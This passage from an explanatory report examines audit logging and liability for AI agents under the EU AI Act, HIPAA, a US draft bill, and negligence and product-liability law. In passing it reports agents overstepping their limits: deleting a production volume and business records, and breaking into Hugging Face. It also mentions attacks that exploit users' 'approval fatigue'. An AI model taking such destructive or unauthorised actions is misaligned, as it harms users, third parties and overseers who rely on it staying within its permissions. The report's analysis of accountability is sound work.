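| US audit-control rule for health records | Healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors | None stated for the logs | The federal health department; patients can get a list of some disclosures |
| AI AGENT Act (June 2026 draft, not law) | Agents that act for consumers on large platforms, and in effect their providers | None stated | The user, on request |

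### Logging under the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires automatic logs only for systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events throughout their lifetime. *Article 19*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, to keep the logs it controls. It must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26(6), which Flux Point Studios quotes in a compliance guide, sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, which is usually the operator.

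A log could satisfy Article 12 and still omit most of the fields in Maria's record. *Article 12*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires logs to cover events that help identify risks and monitor the system in use. It lists specific fields only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. It does not mention write sets, the owners of changed records or protection against alteration.

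The six-month minimum is also short compared with how long some errors go unnoticed. Anthropic took six to eight months to find its January incident, so an operator that kept its logs for only six months could have deleted the evidence before anyone looked.

None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing late technical standards and an excessive burden on companies. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit decisions, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The amendments did not change the wording of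 Articles 12, 19 and 26.

### Why many agents fall outside the high-risk rules

A system's purpose determines whether it is high-risk, regardless of whether its actions can be undone. Annex III lists neither editing code nor tidying a sales database, so the agents at PocketOS and Maria's company would probably not be subject to the logging duties.

Even an agent used in a listed field may be exempt. Surapani and colleagues point out that Article 6(3) exempts systems that only perform a narrow procedural task, improve finished human work, look for patterns in past decisions or do preparatory work, if they don't materially influence a decision. The Act's introductory text includes the example of a system that detects duplicates among many applications. An agent that does this for a hiring department could be exempt from the logging duty, even though deleting a genuine application by mistake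 would deprive someone of the chance of a job. The exemption never covers systems that profile people.

The provider of a general-purpose agent may not intend it for any high-risk use. An operator that uses one to screen job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the provider's duties as well as its own. Under the 2026 amendments, the original provider must then supply documentation, disclose known failure modes and give technical access, unless it has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. A vendor can specify this in its terms of use.

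The amendments include "Agentic AI" in a list of codes that describe what certification bodies are qualified to assess, but this code doesn't make agents high-risk.

### Health records in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, so logging duties come mainly from rules for particular sectors. The audit-control rule is part of the security regulations under HIPAA, the health privacy law. It requires healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors to have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems that hold electronic health information. A hospital that stores logs but never examines them therefore doesn't comply.

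The rule covers an agent's actions in such a system just as it covers a nurse's. The same regulations require a unique identifier for each user, so an agent that works under a doctor's login undermines the record. But the rule doesn't specify which fields to log or how long to keep the logs. A separate provision requires organisations to keep certain compliance documents for six years, and many keep their logs that long to be safe. Surapani and colleagues add that HIPAA's audit requirements assume a single application, but an agent's task may leave records in several.

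### The AI AGENT Act

The *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, a June 2026 discussion draft from the Office of Senator Mark Warner, would create the first federal logging duty aimed specifically at consumer agents. The draft would let people appoint an agent to act for them on any online platform with more than 50 million US customers. The agent would have to keep real-time records of what it does for the user and provide them on request. It could pass its authority to another agent only with the user's express, specific and revocable permission.

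*Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) proposes a registry of "trusted AI agents". Providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, before their agents could use the platforms' interfaces. But the draft lets the FTC accept a provider's own statement that it complies, and gives the FTC or a certification body up to 180 days to evaluate it. The FTC could remove a provider that breaks the rules, and would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine.

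The draft's duty to keep records does not cover anything the user has told the agent to delete. This protects users' privacy, but it also lets them destroy evidence of harm to others. Suppose a user has an agent post a neighbour's private photos and then delete its record of the post. The neighbour would have to rely on whatever records the platform had kept. It is odd that the user can have this record deleted when, under the draft, no contract or user consent can waive an agent's duties.

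Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It isn't clear whether the introduced version keeps the exception. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) lists "real-time auditable records" among that version's duties but doesn't mention an exception. The official record of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to the Commerce Committee the day it was introduced and lists no cosponsors. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

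### What affected third parties can see

These rules serve users and regulators much better than they serve affected third parties. Under the AI Act, authorities can demand the logs of a high-risk system. Under Warner's draft, the user can see the records, and only users, platforms and agents can file a complaint under its procedure. The draft also creates a working group on harm from agents' mistakes, but the group covers only harm to businesses and the government.

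There are exceptions, although none gives access to the log itself. Anyone can complain to a regulator about a breach of the AI Act, and people can demand an explanation of certain decisions that relied on a high-risk system. The 2026 amendments let bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, obtain documentation through the authority that supervises the market. HIPAA goes furthest, letting patients request a list of disclosures of their data over the past six years. The list leaves out disclosures for treatment, payment and routine operations, and it doesn't cover deletions, so a patient couldn't use it to find out that an agent had deleted their record.

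In Europe, Maria's colleagues benefit more from the right to see when and why an organisation used their data than from any rule written for AI.

### Who should log what

Where no law assigns the work, companies can still agree on who does it. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) propose a division of the work in a nonbinding companion report to the Singapore Consensus, to which more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed.

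| Party | Its part in the audit trail |
|---|---|
| Agent developer | Build logging that captures inputs, tool calls, arguments, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, plus a view in which users can inspect what the agent did for them |
| Operator | Adapt the logging to its own setting, protect the log from tampering, and set up monitoring and alerts |
| Whoever runs the orchestration layer | Keep the trail coherent across agents and organisations |

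The developer's list includes plans that the agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions, which goes well beyond what Article 12 requires. Model developers and cloud platforms have no part in the audit trail, but the report gives them related duties under identity. A model developer should announce significant changes to a model so that operators can recheck their agents' credentials. A cloud platform should tie credentials to the environment where the agent runs, so that a stolen credential is useless elsewhere.

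The division has the same gap as the laws, because the view of an agent's actions is meant for the agent's users. Bengio and colleagues also describe a 2026 guide from China's internet regulator that calls for a central platform with details of each agent's developer, deployment method and certification. If the public could search that platform, it would at least help third parties find out whom to ask.

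NIST launched an initiative on standards for AI agents in 2026. According to Surapani and colleagues, the concept paper for its agent identity project identifies non-repudiation and the integrity of audit trails as gaps, and calls for logs that agents can't tamper with. Non-repudiation means that someone who authorised or performed an action can't credibly deny it later. Surapani and colleagues also cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and the company Strata, in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems.

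NIST's guidance is voluntary, but its work could still influence the law. Warner's draft would have NIST identify or write standards for agents' records. A court deciding whether an operator was careless may also ask whether the operator followed recognised practice.

### The case for holding each party liable

A duty to keep records doesn't determine who pays for the harm the records reveal. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the AI AGENT Act doesn't specify when an agent legally binds its user, or who bears the loss when an agent acts without authority. In February 2025, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposal for a directive on AI liability. Claims therefore depend mostly on the older laws of agency, negligence and product liability.

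Under agency law, people answer for what others do with their authority. An AI agent isn't an agent in this sense under US law, because it isn't a legal person. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. The result is much the same, since a program's acts count as the acts of whoever uses it. Most US states also have a law that lets software form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. This makes it harder, though not impossible, for the user in the shirt dispute to argue there was no sale.

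The argument for holding the **user** liable is that the user chose the task, stood to gain from it and could have limited it. That is fair if the user asked for the harmful result, but weaker if the user couldn't have known what the agent could do, as when Crane created a token for web domains without knowing it could also delete a volume. Users who are employees seldom bear the loss, because an employer is normally liable to outsiders for what its staff do in the course of their work.

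The **operator** is usually the easiest party to hold responsible, since it chose the agent, set its permissions and could have required approval. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's wrong advice about refunds. It rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The case concerned advice, but the same argument would be just as weak if an agent had deleted data.

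If a claim rests on negligence, the claimant has to show that the operator failed to take reasonable care. A formula from a 1947 US judgment treats an operator as negligent if it omits a precaution for which

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a 48-hour delay on deletions costs an operator $2,000 a year and would prevent a loss of $500,000 that has a 1% chance of happening each year. P × L is then $5,000, so leaving out the delay looks negligent. Real cases are less tidy, because nobody knows P for a new kind of agent.

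US negligence law often denies third parties compensation for purely financial loss if they have no contract with the defendant. A customer who lost a day's pay waiting for an engineer whose visit had been cancelled might get nothing, even if the operator was plainly careless.

The main way to hold the **model developer** liable is through product liability, under which a claimant has to prove a defect but usually not carelessness. US courts disagree about whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that product liability claims over a chatbot could go ahead insofar as they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties later settled, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

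The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers the destruction of data only for private individuals, and only if they don't use the data professionally. Someone whose agent deletes the family photos could claim compensation, but PocketOS and its rental firms could not.

Developers have a reasonable defence too, because they don't choose the permissions each operator gives an agent, and any general-purpose model will sometimes make mistakes. The defence is weaker when the developer also runs the agents. In the Hugging Face break-in, which about 700 agents carried out according to Davis Wright Tremaine, OpenAI had both built the models and set up the test.

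A **tool provider** can argue that it carried out a valid request made with a valid credential. But the provider designed the tool, knows which operations destroy data, and can often add a delay or a confirmation more cheaply than thousands of customers can each build their own. Railway added such a delay after the PocketOS deletion. US federal courts generally don't accept a later fix as proof of negligence, because that would discourage companies from making fixes.

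Suppliers can also be liable under agency law. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants sued the supplier of screening software that employers had used to reject them. A federal court in California accepted in 2024 that the supplier could be liable as the employers' agent, and in May 2025 it let the age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of a larger group. Neither order decided whether Workday had discriminated. Like the chatbot cases, the case shows which arguments a court will hear, but it offers only indirect guidance on an agent that deletes data.

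### What a log can prove

| Issue | What a log can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The instruction, the token's permissions, the approval and the question the user saw | Whether the user meant to allow this particular action |
| Notice | Earlier errors, and warnings that staff received | Whether a careful operator would have acted on them |
| Causation | The tool call, the records it changed, and how often a rerun has the same result | How to divide the loss between several causes |

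Surapani and colleagues distinguish between proving that someone's key signed a grant of authority, which digital signatures do reliably, and proving that the person intended what followed. Proving intent remains an open problem even with the best cryptography, because a model's unpredictable choices lie between the task a person approved and the tool call that did the damage. The researchers suggest asking a person to approve consequential actions directly, or formally proving that an action falls within the original instruction.

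A log can hurt the company that keeps it by showing that the company knew about a risk. If Maria's company had received three complaints about wrongly deleted duplicates in September, its records would show that it already knew about the risk in October. This may tempt companies to log less. The EU's new directive partly counters that temptation, since a court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence and must presume that the product was defective if the defendant doesn't comply.

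Two people could accept every entry in a log and still disagree about who ought to bear the loss. It could reasonably fall on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply, whoever profits from the agent, whoever can best insure against it, or whoever agreed to it in a contract. In the PocketOS case, the first principle might favour a claim against the hosting company, and the second a claim against the company that sells the agent. Davis Wright Tremaine advise companies to settle logging, incident notice and liability in their contracts with agent suppliers, but affected third parties have no such contract.

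### Do records just shift blame to the user?

Critics could object that audit trails mainly protect operators. An operator designs the approval screen, sends dozens of requests a day and records every click. When something goes wrong, it can produce a log entry showing that the user approved the action. Users can't realistically study every request, and Bengio and colleagues cite Google DeepMind research on attacks that exploit this "approval fatigue".

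The objection is right about logs that record only the click, but a fuller log can be evidence that the company's approval process didn't work. For example, it might show that Maria received 60 requests that day, spent an average of three seconds on each, and saw an incomplete question. Operators should therefore record the question, how long it was on screen, and how many others the user had recently answered. These details also reveal a good deal about how Maria works, so they belong in the restricted store with her prompts.

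Clicking to approve an action also has limited legal effect. Maria's approval may matter in a dispute with her employer, but she couldn't consent on behalf of six colleagues or 396 customers. Under Warner's draft, no form of user consent would remove an agent's duties. The EU's new product liability rules likewise don't let a company exclude its liability to an injured person by contract.

The operator still has a large advantage because it holds the log and can choose which entries to produce. Maria should be able to see the whole record of any action her employer blames on her and check it against a hash held outside the company.
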